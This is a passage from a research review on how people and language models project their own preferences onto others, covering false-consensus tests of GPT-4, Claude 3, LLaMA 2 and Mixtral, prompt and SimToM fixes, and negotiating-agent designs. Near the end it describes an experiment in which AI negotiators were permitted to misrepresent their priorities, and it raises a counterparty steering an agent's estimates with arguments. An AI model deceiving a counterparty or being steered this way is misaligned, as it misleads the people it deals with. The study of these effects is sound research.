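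A low offer leaves the agent more money if it succeeds, but the most profitable offer, given what these owners would accept, was $6.50. It would have succeeded 62% of the time and earned an agent $2.15 on average, compared with the 75 cents the agents actually earned.

Van Boven and colleagues ran another experiment to test whether the agents' own state of mind was responsible. They gave 29 of the 54 agents a mug to keep before the agents made an offer for someone else's. Agents with mugs offered $6.24 on average, compared with $5.36 from those without. Nothing about the owners had changed, so the difference must have come from the agents. The result also counts against the idea that agents were knowingly gambling on low offers, since a free mug would, if anything, have made them more willing to gamble. The evidence about the agents' beliefs is weaker, because agents with mugs predicted a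 selling price of $5.35 and the others predicted $4.90, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Practice taught agents the price of a particular item, but not that owners in general value things more than buyers do. In further research that Van Boven and colleagues describe, agents made offers to five owners in turn and, after each offer, learned the lowest price the owner would accept. By the fifth round, their offers nearly matched the owners' prices. When a new item came up for sale, the offers fell back to where they had started.

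People who failed to make a deal also tended to blame the other person. On a seven-point scale, they rated greed 5.34 on average as the explanation, and the endowment effect 4.17. In a longer negotiation, a mistaken estimate could turn into hostility this way.

These agents projected their own preferences. The hypothetical buyer had given no opinion of the mug, so the agents had no valuation from their principal to project. They were also bargaining for their own earnings.

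Medical surrogates are another case. They are supposed to make the treatment decisions that patients who can no longer decide for themselves would have made. *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments* (Fagerlin et al., 2001) reports two studies of how well they do this, one with 60 college students who each predicted a parent's wishes, and one with 361 elderly outpatients and their chosen surrogates. The surrogates read descriptions of end-of-life situations, predicted whether the other person would want life-sustaining treatment, and said what they would want themselves.

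Surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patient's. Most errors occurred when surrogates wrongly assumed that the patient shared their wishes. Even so, predictions that matched the surrogate's own wishes were correct more often than those that went against them. Close relatives and chosen surrogates probably resemble the patient in many ways, and if so, the rule in the previous section would justify a good deal of projection.

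The surrogates also projected their own preferences. Unlike negotiators, they had no counterparty, because the patient was both the principal and the person whose wishes they had to estimate. An agent bargaining for a client could project the client's priorities, rather than its own, onto the other side, but neither the mug experiments nor the surrogate studies tested for this.

### Imagining the other side's view

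An obvious remedy is to tell people to put themselves in the other person's position. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley asked 336 people whether this would improve accuracy on tasks such as recognising a fake smile or predicting a partner's taste in films. About two-thirds expected that it would.

Eyal and colleagues then ran 25 experiments and found that telling people to take another person's perspective did not consistently make their judgments more accurate. If anything, accuracy fell slightly overall, while people's confidence sometimes rose. The instruction did make people rely less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

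Reducing projection can look like improving accuracy because researchers often study situations in which the two sides are known to disagree. In those situations, any method that reduces projection will make people more accurate, even if they have learned nothing about the other person. Eyal and colleagues compare this to someone who habitually calls tails when betting on a two-headed coin. Breaking the habit improves the bettor's results, even though the bettor has learned nothing about the coin. When two people are alike, reducing projection can make their predictions worse. Married couples in a 1987 study by Hoch would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately by giving their own.

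Van Boven and colleagues tried a similar exercise. Before making an offer, about half of the agents in one experiment imagined that they owned a mug and wrote down the lowest price they would accept. They wrote $5.45 on average, while the real owners wanted $7.38, because they did not imagine how much more they would value the mug if they owned it. The exercise did not lead to better offers. Agents who did it offered $6.00, which was not significantly different from the $6.40 offered by those who skipped it.

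Results on deals are more encouraging. In *Perspective Taking as a Means to Overcome Motivational Barriers in Negotiations*, Trötschel, Hüffmeier and colleagues had 80 pairs of students play a divorcing couple dividing nine possessions, such as a piano and a tent. In half the pairs, each person could improve their chance of a cash prize by scoring more points individually, and in the other half by scoring more points as a pair. The researchers advised some pairs to focus on the other party's intentions and interests, and the rest to focus on their own and not let the other party distract them. If a pair could not agree on an item, neither person got any points for it.

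Among pairs playing for themselves, those with the perspective-taking advice averaged 55.95 points per person, and those without it averaged 48.77. The best possible average was 57. Pairs playing for a joint score averaged about 56 with or without the advice.

Much of the benefit came from reaching agreement at all. Even the worst way of dividing all nine items would have averaged 51 points, so some pairs in the group that averaged 48.77 must have left items undivided. In a second study, Trötschel and colleagues found that advice to take the other side's perspective did not help when the two sides cared equally about every issue and had nothing to trade. In a third, self-interested pairs who took the other's perspective avoided deadlock by trading concessions across issues. However, the comparison group was advised to ignore the other party, which may have made those negotiators worse and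 exaggerated the benefit of perspective-taking.

The students judged each other's priorities poorly throughout. After the first study's negotiation, they ranked money, leisure and personal mementoes by how much they thought the other person cared about each. Trötschel and colleagues scored each ranking by adding up how many places each interest was from its true position, so 0 was perfect and 4 was the worst possible score. Students who got the perspective-taking advice averaged about 2.7 and the others about 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

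Someone who ranked three interests at random would be off by 2.67 on average, so the perspective-takers did no better than guessing. The experiment had given the two sides exactly opposite rankings, so a student who copied their own would have been off by 4. The other group's 3.1 is consistent with about a third of the students projecting their own ranking and the rest guessing, but it could have other causes, since two other wrong rankings also score 4. Most groups still came close to the best possible deals without knowing what the other side cared about most. Perhaps they learned which items the other person wanted without working out the reasons.

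### Asking the other side

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues found that people made more accurate predictions about another person when they could talk to that person, but not when they only tried to imagine that person's view. This result fits the early negotiation studies, in which people learned about each other mainly by talking.

Bazerman similarly tells negotiators to ask many questions and to reveal some of their own priorities, because the other side may respond in kind. If the other side won't answer, he suggests making several offers at once that are worth the same to the negotiator. In the lease example, the tenant could offer the landlord a choice between $2,000 for 12 months from June and $1,800 for 24 months from July, each worth 50 points to the tenant. The landlord would prefer the second, by 60 points to 40, which would show the tenant that lease length matters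 more to the landlord than rent and start date combined.

An opponent also has a reason to lie, which a friend or spouse usually doesn't. *A Nasty but Effective Negotiation Strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) reports a simulation in which negotiators misrepresented their interests in 28% of negotiations. They pretended to disagree on an issue where both sides wanted the same thing, to gain an advantage on other issues. For example, a landlord who wants a June start as much as the tenant does could claim to prefer July, then agree to June in return for a higher rent. A tenant who already expects the landlord to want the opposite on everything would have little reason to doubt the claim.

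## Language models given the 1977 stories

The simplest test of whether a language model projects is to give it the experiment that first measured the false-consensus effect in people. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) did this in *People will agree what I think*, using the four stories by Ross and colleagues about a supermarket commercial, term papers, a speeding ticket and space spending. They checked whether a model's estimate of what other people would choose changes with the choice it has supposedly made. This measures projection but not accuracy, because nobody knows how the imagined people would really choose.

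### Forty invented students

Choi and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B between February and June 2024. Each model played 40 undergraduates, split evenly between men and women and between Koreans and European Americans. The prompt gave only each student's name, gender and nationality.

Measuring the effect requires participants on both sides of each choice, but the models rarely split when they could choose freely. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, all 40 personas made the same choice, which never happened with the Stanford students. For example, GPT-4 always signed the supermarket's release, and Claude 3 always refused.

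Choi and colleagues therefore assigned the choices. An experimenter can write the model's turns in a chat as well as the user's, so they told a story, asked the persona to choose, and inserted one of the two options as the model's answer. They then asked what percentage of "your peers" would choose each option. Their article describes the target as the general public, but the prompt used "peers", as the 1977 questionnaire did. Every persona received both options in every story, which gave 320 estimates per model.

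In the original study, people who chose differently may also have understood the story differently. Assigning the choices removes this problem too, because the same 40 personas are on both sides of the comparison, so any gap must come from the inserted answer. That answer could still affect the gap indirectly, by changing how the model interprets the story.

Choi and colleagues knew of only one earlier test, which used medical questions and gave models statements about what "most of your colleagues believe". They point out that a model that goes along with such a statement may be conforming to others rather than assuming that others share its view.

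### How far the estimates moved

The table compares the models' gaps with those from 1977, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a model's gap as statistically significant. All four human gaps were significant.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Students in 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0* | 11.3* | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3* | 25.5* | 1.0* | 40.5* | 18.3 |
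| Speeding ticket | 2.5* | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3* | 20.1 |
| Space spending | 20.0* | 9.1* | 17.8* | 3.3* | 8.9 |

Each model showed a significant gap in three of the four stories. The average gap was about 14 points for Claude 3 and Mixtral and 8 for GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, compared with 17 for the students. The gaps varied a lot between stories. Mixtral's was under 1 point on term papers and 40.5 on the supermarket commercial, where it estimated that 76.3% of peers would sign if the persona had signed and 35.8% if the persona had refused.

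For space spending, Choi and colleagues give the human figure as 17.2, which is the average over all four stories. The correct figure, from Ross and colleagues, is 8.9. By that figure, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 projected about twice as much as people did on this story, and Claude 3 about as much. The comparison is rough because the wording differed. The story describes a proposal to revive the space programme. Participants in 1977 estimated how many peers would vote for the proposed funding, while the models had to choose whether to vote for or against a "cutback", a word that doesn't appear in the story.

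Some of the statistically significant gaps are small. LLaMA 2's gap on the supermarket story was one point, and the published test statistics imply that 36 of its 40 personas gave the same estimate, 70%, whichever option they had. When nearly all the answers are identical, a few exceptions are enough for significance. The 40 personas are also one model with a few words changed, rather than independent people, and Choi and colleagues had turned off the random variation in its answers. The tests therefore show that a gap persists when the name changes, but not that it would appear in a fifth story.

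Some of the larger gaps seem to come from a simple rule that puts 60% of peers on the persona's side, whichever side that is. GPT-4's estimates fit this rule on space spending, and Claude 3's fit it on term papers. On term papers, GPT-4 estimated that about 60% of peers would prefer individual papers even when the persona had chosen a group paper.

Choi and colleagues suspect that training models to be cautious about legal and ethical matters reduced the gaps in the speeding ticket story, but they did not test this.

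### The check with free choices

Inserting an answer might itself have produced the effect. Choi and colleagues could check this only in the four cases where a model's personas had disagreed when choosing freely.

| Model and story | Free choices of the 40 personas | Gap with free choices | Gap with assigned choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, term paper | 37 individual, 3 group | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3, speeding ticket | 20 pay, 20 contest | 1.0 | 0.0 |
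| GPT-4, space spending | 9 for cutback, 31 against | 20.0* | 20.0* |
| LLaMA 2, space spending | 31 for cutback, 9 against | 20.5* | 17.8* |

They concluded that the effect also appears with free choices. This is true of space spending, but the other two gaps were not significant. More usefully, the free and assigned gaps were similar in all four cases, which suggests that the models treated an inserted answer much like one of their own.

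In both versions, the models chose before they estimated, while the students in the original story experiment estimated first. In the 1977 questionnaire study, half the students described themselves first and half estimated first, and Ross and colleagues found that the order had no relevant effect. The order could matter more for a language model, because its choice appears in the text directly above the question.

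The free choices also provide some evidence about the leanings a model has from training. On the speeding ticket, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral contested the charge with all 40 personas. Yet even when the persona had contested, they estimated that 60%, 70% and 56.5% of peers, respectively, would pay the fine. If they had projected their own leaning, they should have expected most students to contest. On term papers, the models nearly always chose to write individually and mostly expected others to do the same. That is weak evidence of projection, because most real students made the same choice.

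### Nationality and gender

The persona's nationality significantly changed the size of the gap in 5 of the 16 combinations. In three of them, the gap was larger for Korean personas than for European American ones. GPT-4's gap on the supermarket story was 15.5 points for Koreans and 1.0 for European Americans, Claude 3's on the same story was 31.0 and 20.0, and LLaMA 2's on term papers was 17.5 and 5.0. In the other two, the gap was smaller for Korean personas. Claude 3's gap on space spending was 1.0 for Koreans and about 17 for European Americans, and LLaMA 2's gaps on the supermarket story differed by 2 points.

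Choi and colleagues also reprint results from a 2019 study of real students by Incheol Choi and Oona Cha. The gap on the supermarket story was 39 points among Koreans and 9 among Americans, and the gap on the term-paper story was 29 among Koreans and 14 among Americans. Three of the models' differences match this human pattern. The models may have learned a real cultural difference from their training text, or a stereotype that happens to fit these two stories.

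Gender made a significant difference in only 2 of the 16 combinations. For example, GPT-4's gap on the speeding ticket was 5 points for men and zero for women.

### Is an assigned choice evidence about other people?

Dawes defended projection on the grounds that a person's own choice is a sample of one, but this doesn't apply to an option that an experimenter assigns. Every persona received both options, so anyone who knew the procedure would learn nothing about students from the assigned choice and should give the same estimate under either option.

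But nobody told the models about the procedure. As far as the conversation showed, an undergraduate had faced a decision and made it, and within the story that is a fact about one student. How much it should count depends on how likely the choice is to be genuine. Let q be the probability that the persona chose as a randomly picked student would, and suppose that otherwise a coin flip decided. If every share of signers was equally likely beforehand, the estimated share after the persona signs is:

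1/2 + q/6

After a refusal, the estimate is 1/2 − q/6, so the justified gap is q/3. This gives Dawes's 33 points when the choice is certainly genuine (q = 1) and zero when it is certainly a coin flip (q = 0). The 20-point gaps of GPT-4 and Claude 3 would be justified if q were 0.6.

Like Dawes's calculation, the formula assumes that the estimator has no other information about students. This assumption is hard to defend for a language model, whose training text contains a lot about how people behave, so the justified gap is probably smaller.

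However, the prompt told the model it was an undergraduate, and an undergraduate knows much less than the model does. By Dawes's argument, a moderate gap can therefore be reasonable if the model answers as the student in the story, but not if it answers from everything it has learned. A model that plays a student well might even reproduce the false-consensus effect as part of the role, and the experiment can't distinguish this from the model making the error itself.

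### Newer models

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Choi and colleagues published them in conference proceedings in April 2025, but they tested models from early 2024 or before, which the developers have since replaced.

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran the 1977 experiments on ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They used the four stories, the questionnaire and the imagined sandwich-board request, and let the simulated students choose freely. Their main score is the probability that a model's data and the human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists.

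In a later report on the same benchmark, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), the models' scores on individual cognition ranged from 0.37 to 0.67. Each score averages results from the false-consensus study and three others, on anchoring, framing and intuitive judgements of probability, so the scores don't show whether any of the models projected. They also depend heavily on the method. Google's Gemma 4 26b, with no persona, scored 0.11 in the first report and 0.40 in the second, after Liu and colleagues changed which findings they scored and how they averaged them.

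Letting the models choose freely can also result in almost every simulated student making the same choice, which leaves hardly anyone to compare them with. This problem led Choi and colleagues to assign the options. Liu and colleagues suspect that models predict a typical participant's response and so don't reproduce the variety found among real people.

*Item-Mean Surrogates*, another 2026 paper, examines how well a model can recover individual people's answers to a newer survey, in which they stated their own support for ten policies and estimated the public's. A model could do this by predicting how much each person projects, without projecting its own views.

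Another difficulty is that models have probably read about the 1977 study. Bose (2026) found in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* that such knowledge can greatly affect models' answers in another classic experiment, in which people go along with a group's obviously wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b never went along with the group when Bose presented the original task as routine, but did so in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models almost never went along with the group in either case.

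Choi and colleagues did not name the experiment, which makes this explanation less likely, but they used the original stories almost word for word. Liu and colleagues found that rewording two other classic studies changed the agreement scores by at most 5.2 percentage points, but they did not test this on the false-consensus stories.

### Estimating a public and estimating an opponent

The models estimated the choices of the persona's peers, students who faced the same decision and had no stake in what the persona did. A counterparty faces a different decision and has reason to hide its payoffs.

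In the lease example, the equivalent of the 1977 question would be how many other tenants care most about rent. Tenants have a lot in common, so this tenant's priorities are some evidence about the rest. But the tenant's agent needs to know how much one landlord cares about rent compared with lease length, and the tenant's priorities may be no guide to that. In that case, a gap that would be reasonable in an estimate of peers would be a mistake.

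The experiment shows that a line of text recording "your" choice can change a model's answers about other people when everything else stays the same. A negotiating agent's instructions contain a similar line, which states its principal's priorities. This similarity is a good reason to test whether the agent projects those priorities onto the counterparty, but it isn't evidence that the agent does so. A model might predict that students will agree with each other and that landlords will disagree with tenants. It would then be more likely to predict a conflict where none exists than to assume agreement.

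The size of the effect doesn't carry over to the lease model either. If choosing an option counts as 1 and rejecting it as 0, GPT-4's 20-point gap on space spending resembles λ = 0.2 in that model, because its estimate moved by 0.2 when its own choice changed by 1. The same calculation for term papers gives 0.003. Neither number is a sensible guess for λ when the other party is a landlord, since the results vary so much between two stories about the same kind of people.

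Even the zero gaps are weak evidence that a model won't project its own preferences onto an opposing party. LLaMA 2 estimated that 70% of students would pay the speeding fine, whatever the persona had done, perhaps because it already had a strong prior about speeding fines. It would have much less information about what a particular landlord wants.

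## Prompts that strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect in language models

In a second study, Choi and colleagues tested whether other lines in the prompt could counter any effect that a line recording a persona's choice has on a model's estimate of other people. They used the same four models, 40 invented students and four stories, and varied the text before the estimate and the amount of reasoning the prompt asked for. Like their first study, this one measures projection onto peers, not onto an opponent, and it doesn't measure accuracy.

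### Adding an argument to the prompt

As before, the experimenters inserted one of the two options as the persona's choice. In three of the four conditions, they then added a paragraph of just under 70 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), also written as the persona's words. Every prompt ended with the question, "What % of your peers do you estimate would each option?"

- With no added information, the question followed directly after the choice.
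- Supportive information gave reasons for the choice. A Claude 3 persona who had signed the supermarket's release continued, "I would sign the release because I genuinely enjoy shopping at the supermarket".
- Opposing information gave reasons for the other option. The same persona, having signed, continued, "I would not sign the release because I value my privacy".
- Irrelevant information described a party in space, where "colorful unicorns dance vigorously against the mysterious night sky".

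Each model had written its own arguments for and against. The table shows the false-consensus gap in percentage points, first with no added information and then with an opposing argument. A negative gap means the model gave a lower estimate of an option's popularity when the persona had chosen it.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | 8.3 → −9.5 | 25.5 → −29.5 | 1.0 → −3.3 | 40.5 → −33.0 |
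| Speeding ticket | 2.5 → −9.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 9.3 → −31.0 |
| Space spending | 20.0 → 0.0 | 9.1 → 0.0 | 17.8 → −19.0 | 3.3 → 1.6 |
| Term paper | 0.3 → 0.0 | 20.0 → 0.0 | 11.3 → 0.0 | 0.9 → 27.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that opposing information can reduce the false-consensus effect. The gap usually fell, but in 7 of the 16 cases it fell below zero, and Mixtral's gap on term papers rose from almost nothing to 27.3 points. The average size of the gap, ignoring sign, was 10.6 points without an argument and 10.2 with an opposing one, so the estimates depended on the conversation about as much as before.

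Supportive arguments had an inconsistent effect. They significantly widened the gap in four cases, including GPT-4's on the supermarket story, which rose from 8.3 to 20.0, and significantly narrowed it in two. Choi and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, because nearly all the estimates lay between 20% and 80%. But a ceiling can't fully explain the results, because Claude 3's two estimates on space spending were 60.0% and 50.9%, which left plenty of room for a wider gap, and the gap was only 5.0 with a supportive argument.

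The paragraph about unicorns serves as a control, and it shows that unrelated text can also change the result. It raised GPT-4's gap on the supermarket story to 19.5, almost exactly as much as the supportive argument did. On term papers, it reduced Claude 3's gap from 20.0 to zero, as the opposing argument did. In those two cases, the content of the argument may not have mattered. It seems to have mattered for the reversals on the supermarket story, because the unicorn paragraph left Claude 3's gap at 27.7 and Mixtral's at 40.0.

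### Did the opposing argument remove the bias?

An unbiased estimate would be the same whichever option the persona had chosen, and it would stay the same if the argument changed sides. We can check this, because each model saw all four pairings of a choice with an argument. The supportive gap compares the case where choice and argument both favour signing with the case where both favour refusing. In the opposing gap, the choice and the argument point in different directions. So:

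average effect of the choice = (supportive gap + opposing gap) / 2

average effect of the argument = (supportive gap − opposing gap) / 2

For the supermarket story this gives, in rounded points:

| Model | Supportive gap | Opposing gap | Effect of the choice | Effect of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.0 | −9.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.0 | −29.5 | 0 | 29 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 20.0 | −3.3 | 8 | 12 |
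| Mixtral 8x7B | 47.9 | −33.0 | 7 | 40 |

Claude 3's estimates followed the argument completely. Once the persona had given reasons, it made no difference which option it had chosen first.

Some of the zeros in the earlier table also come from two influences that cancel out. GPT-4's gap on space spending was zero with an opposing argument but 20.0 with a supportive one, so the persona's choice and the argument each moved the estimate by 10 points. With the opposing argument, the model still used the persona's choice, but the argument offset it.

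The wording of the arguments suggests a simpler explanation for the reversals. Most of the arguments begin with a phrase like "I chose" or "I would", so an opposing argument also includes a statement of the opposite choice. For example, a persona signs and then says it would not sign. If the model treats the later statement as the real choice, a gap of −29.5 is the ordinary false-consensus effect with the options relabelled, and the prompt did not reduce projection.

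Because the argument always came after the choice, the study can't show whether its influence was due to its content, its position or the announcement of a new choice. A clearer test would attribute the argument to someone else and vary the order. The arguments also differed in quality. Claude 3's case for a group paper ends by praising individual work, and LLaMA 2's case for an individual paper barely makes sense.

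An agent can be right to change its estimate after reading an argument, since a good reason to refuse might persuade other people too. But a negotiating agent reads many arguments from a counterparty that wants to influence it, and if its estimate followed the latest argument, the counterparty could steer the estimate. Choi and colleagues did not test this, and their models are now old, but the possibility is a reason for caution about adding one-sided counterarguments to an agent's prompt.

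### Asking for more reasoning

The other half of the study left out the added arguments and varied the depth of reasoning. The direct prompt included the instruction "Just tell your answer without any reasoning", while the simple prompt included "Tell your answer and provide your reasoning." The reasoning-first prompt added "Let's think step by step". The reflection prompt had the model reason step by step and then added, "If required, rewrite your reasoning by applying necessary changes to improve your prediction."

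The name "reasoning first" is slightly misleading, because the prompts in the article's appendix show that the model gives a bare number before the experimenter asks it to think step by step. The first estimate was therefore in the model's context while it reasoned.

This table compares the gaps under the direct prompt with those after reflection.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
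|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | 8.3 → 24.5 | 25.5 → 2.3 | 1.0 → 6.5 | 40.5 → 46.6 |
| Speeding ticket | 2.5 → −2.8 | 0.0 → −48.8 | 0.0 → 21.1 | 9.3 → 19.9 |
| Space spending | 20.0 → 7.5 | 9.1 → −0.9 | 17.8 → 5.8 | 3.3 → 5.4 |
| Term paper | 0.3 → 0.0 | 20.0 → −40.0 | 11.3 → −0.7 | 0.9 → 5.9 |

Choi and colleagues interpret their results as showing that deeper reasoning can reduce the effect, though not for every model and story. Reflection significantly lowered the gap in eight cases and raised it in three. Two of the eight are hard to count as successes. In one, the speeding-ticket story, Claude 3 had given the same estimate whatever the persona did, but after reflection its two estimates differed by 48.8 points in the reverse direction. The average signed gap fell from 10.6 to 3.3 points, but the average absolute gap rose to 14.9.

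Claude 3's reversals may come from the instruction itself. Asking a model to reconsider and "improve your prediction" suggests that its first answer was wrong, and the model could respond by reversing its prediction. Nobody has checked this explanation, but it would be easy to test with a neutral request to answer again.

The reasoning-first prompt did better, reducing the average size of the gap to between 6.6 and 7.8 points, depending on one doubtful figure. That figure is GPT-4's gap on space spending, which the article gives as 0.3 under this prompt. The article also reports no significant difference from the direct prompt's 20.0, so the true figure is probably close to 20. Mixtral's gap on the supermarket story fell from 40.5 to 14.6. (Text copies of the article show 116 in the main table, which is impossible for a difference between two percentages. The detailed results give 14.6.)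 There were exceptions here too, such as GPT-4's gap on term papers, which went from 0.3 to −20.0.

Choi and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's results are uneven because the model is too small to benefit from step-by-step reasoning, with only about 13 billion of its parameters active at a time. Small size can't explain why reflection nearly tripled the gap on the supermarket story for GPT-4, a much larger model.

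### Combining arguments with reasoning

Choi and colleagues also tried all 16 combinations of added information and reasoning, but didn't test the differences between them for significance. In their results section, they report that the effect was strongest with supportive information and simple reasoning, but in their conclusion they say it was strongest with supportive information and no reasoning. Their appendix fits the first statement better. Supportive information with simple reasoning produced the largest or second-largest gap for Claude 3, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, and no model had its largest gap with supportive information and no reasoning.

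Results in the same appendix conflict with part of the paper's advice on reducing the effect. The conclusion recommends combining opposing information with "multi-step reasoning". With the reasoning-first prompt, this combination brought the gap near zero for GPT-4, Claude 3 and LLaMA 2. With reflection, which also has several steps, opposing information produced GPT-4's largest gap, one of Claude 3's two largest, and the strongest reversal for Mixtral. A developer who followed the advice would need to test the exact prompt on the model being used.

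### A gap of zero can still be a wrong estimate

Claude 3 and LLaMA 2 showed no gap on the speeding ticket in the first study. Both estimated that 70% of students would pay the fine, well above the 46% of real students who chose to in 1977. The comparison is rough because the estimates were for students half a century later, half of them Korean, but it shows that an estimate can be free of projection and still be far off.

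The second study's results tables give only the gap between each pair of estimates, not the estimates themselves. When reflection brought Claude 3's gap on the supermarket story to 2.3, both estimates could have been near 30%, near 80% or near any other value. The study therefore can't support advice on making estimates more accurate, and its advice on reducing projection applies only to opinions attributed to peers.

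### Selecting what the other person knows

A different approach is to have the model take the other person's perspective before it answers. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called SimToM, which uses two prompts. The first gives the model a story and asks, "Which events does {character_name} know about?" The second contains only those events, followed by the question the model has to answer.

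In their example, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, and a man swaps it for oat milk while she isn't looking. A model that reads the whole story often answers that she believes she served oat milk. This error is a projection of knowledge, because the model attributes to the woman something the reader knows but she doesn't. The two prompts remove the swap from the text before the model has to say what she believes.

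Wilf and colleagues tested the method on two sets of short stories, ToMI and BigTOM. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on questions about a character's false belief. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | ToMI | BigTOM |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| SimToM, two prompts | 81.0% | 70.5% |
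| SimToM, both steps in one prompt | 58.8% | 50.8% |
| Events selected by people | 96.0% | 96.0% |

Most of the benefit disappeared when a single prompt gave the model nearly the same instructions but included the full story. Splitting the work into two prompts was not enough on its own either, since accuracy fell to 31.8% and 37.3% when the first prompt asked for general reasoning instead of a selection of events. The benefit seems to have come from removing the misleading facts before the model answered.

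Newer evidence is less favourable to SimToM. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) compared it with other prompts on three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and four sets of stories. SimToM was the best prompt in only one of the 12 combinations of model and story set, where it raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 40.5% to 45.6%. Giving the same model example questions and answers about related stories raised its accuracy to 60.4%. The best prompt differed between models and between sets of stories. All three models are small, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

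Saxena and colleagues also found that a model can identify what someone believes but fail to use that information to predict their behaviour. On one set of stories, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B identified the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Including a reminder of the character's state of mind in the prompt raised the accuracy of its behaviour predictions to 63.2%.

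Neither study asked models to estimate what a negotiating opponent wants. This difference matters because the stories contain everything the model needs, and the method works by removing some of it. A tenant's agent, by contrast, has to infer the landlord's priorities because its prompt doesn't state them. Wilf and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried 30 questions drawn from real-life accounts. Asked for the perspective of someone who hadn't answered a message, GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly inferred that the person might be busy with schoolwork. In other cases it invented facts, and once it built a detailed perspective on a premise that wasn't in the text.

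The experiments on human perspective-taking showed that people who receive similar instructions rely less on their own views without becoming more accurate. It is still unknown whether language models do the same when they estimate preferences.

### Hiding the agent's own payoffs

If SimToM were used in a negotiation, a tenant's agent would first list what the landlord knows. The list should leave out the tenant's private priority weights, because the landlord has never seen them. As a useful side effect, the second prompt, which is about the landlord, would not contain the weights that the agent might project.

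A developer could also build in this separation by using two model calls. In the lease example, the first call would receive the list of issues and the messages and offers so far, and return an estimate of the landlord's weights. The second call would receive that estimate and the tenant's weights, and choose the next offer.

Li and colleagues, who proposed asking for the estimate first, also suggest making the agent's own stake less prominent while it estimates. This advice is untested, because every version of their test showed the reader a point table, leaving no comparison with a reader that had none. A limited search found no other experiments with this design.

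Some recent systems do the reverse. *MIND* (2026), a method for agents that negotiate travel plans, prompts the agent to "Decode the proposer's hidden priority" on a scale from 1 to 10. The same prompt lists the agent's own preferred value and its priority, with a warning not to reveal them. The warning keeps this information from the other agents, but the model still has it as input when estimating the proposer's priority. The prompt ties the estimate to the proposer's wording, with words like "Must" scoring 9 or 10, which might limit projection. The agent needs its own priority only to decide whether to yield or push, so a second prompt could handle that decision.

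*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes a more formal way to separate the opponent's preferences from the agent's own. The method keeps a list of hypotheses about the opponent's preference weights and updates them based on how well each explains the opponent's offers. This calculation doesn't require the agent's own payoffs, but they could still influence the result if the language model that interprets the opponent's messages has access to them.

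Hiding the payoffs can fail to hide the agent's priorities, because the record of the negotiation includes the agent's own messages. If a tenant's agent has written "rent is our main concern", that priority is still in the record. Deleting those messages would make many of the landlord's replies impossible to understand. The model's trained leanings would also remain, and could have more influence once the assigned payoffs are gone.

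Hiding the agent's own weights also has a small drawback. If the two sides' priorities are correlated, the agent loses some useful information about the landlord's, mostly at the start of a negotiation, before the landlord has said anything.

A test of the design would have to compare the estimates with the landlord's true weights, both with the tenant's payoff table visible and with it hidden. Swapping the tenant's payoffs to see whether the estimate changes would not be enough. When the table is hidden, the payoffs can affect the estimate only through the agent's own messages, so a gap near zero is almost guaranteed. Even a more accurate estimate might not lead to better deals, because the agents that Cosentino and colleagues studied made poor use of what they knew.

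## A negotiation experiment that changes only the reader's own payoffs

In the prompt experiments, models estimated what a group of peers would choose. In a September 2026 preprint, Li and colleagues tested estimates of one negotiator's priorities, using the point-table swap described in the first section. This appears to be the most direct test so far of projection from assigned payoffs.

### Negotiations with a known answer

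A program generated 40 scenarios, each about a job offer or a supply contract. Every scenario has five issues, and each issue can be settled at one of five levels. Each side has its own priority weights for the issues, and these sum to 100. No two weights on the same side are equal, so each side has a single top priority and a complete ranking of the issues.

Two of the issues are integrative, one is distributive and one is compatible. The fifth is a filler that matters little to either side. The program also gave the two sides different top priorities and set each side's reservation value at 30% of the most it could get. With five levels on five issues there are 3,125 possible deals, few enough for a computer to score them all and find the exact Pareto frontier.

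Models from two families played each scenario four times, swapping seats, for a total of 160 negotiations. The instructions allowed them to misrepresent their priorities in half the negotiations and required them to be truthful in the rest. On each turn, an agent wrote a message, proposed a complete deal and said whether it accepted the other side's last proposal.

Li and colleagues then kept the transcripts fixed for a series of tests they call probes. In each probe, a model read a transcript, the list of issues and a point table of its own. It then reported its beliefs about one of the negotiators, "the partner": the partner's top priority, full ranking, weights and reservation value, and any compatible issues. It also rated its confidence. A single model answered all 2,880 probes, which covered nine versions for each side of each negotiation.

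### The payoff-swap test

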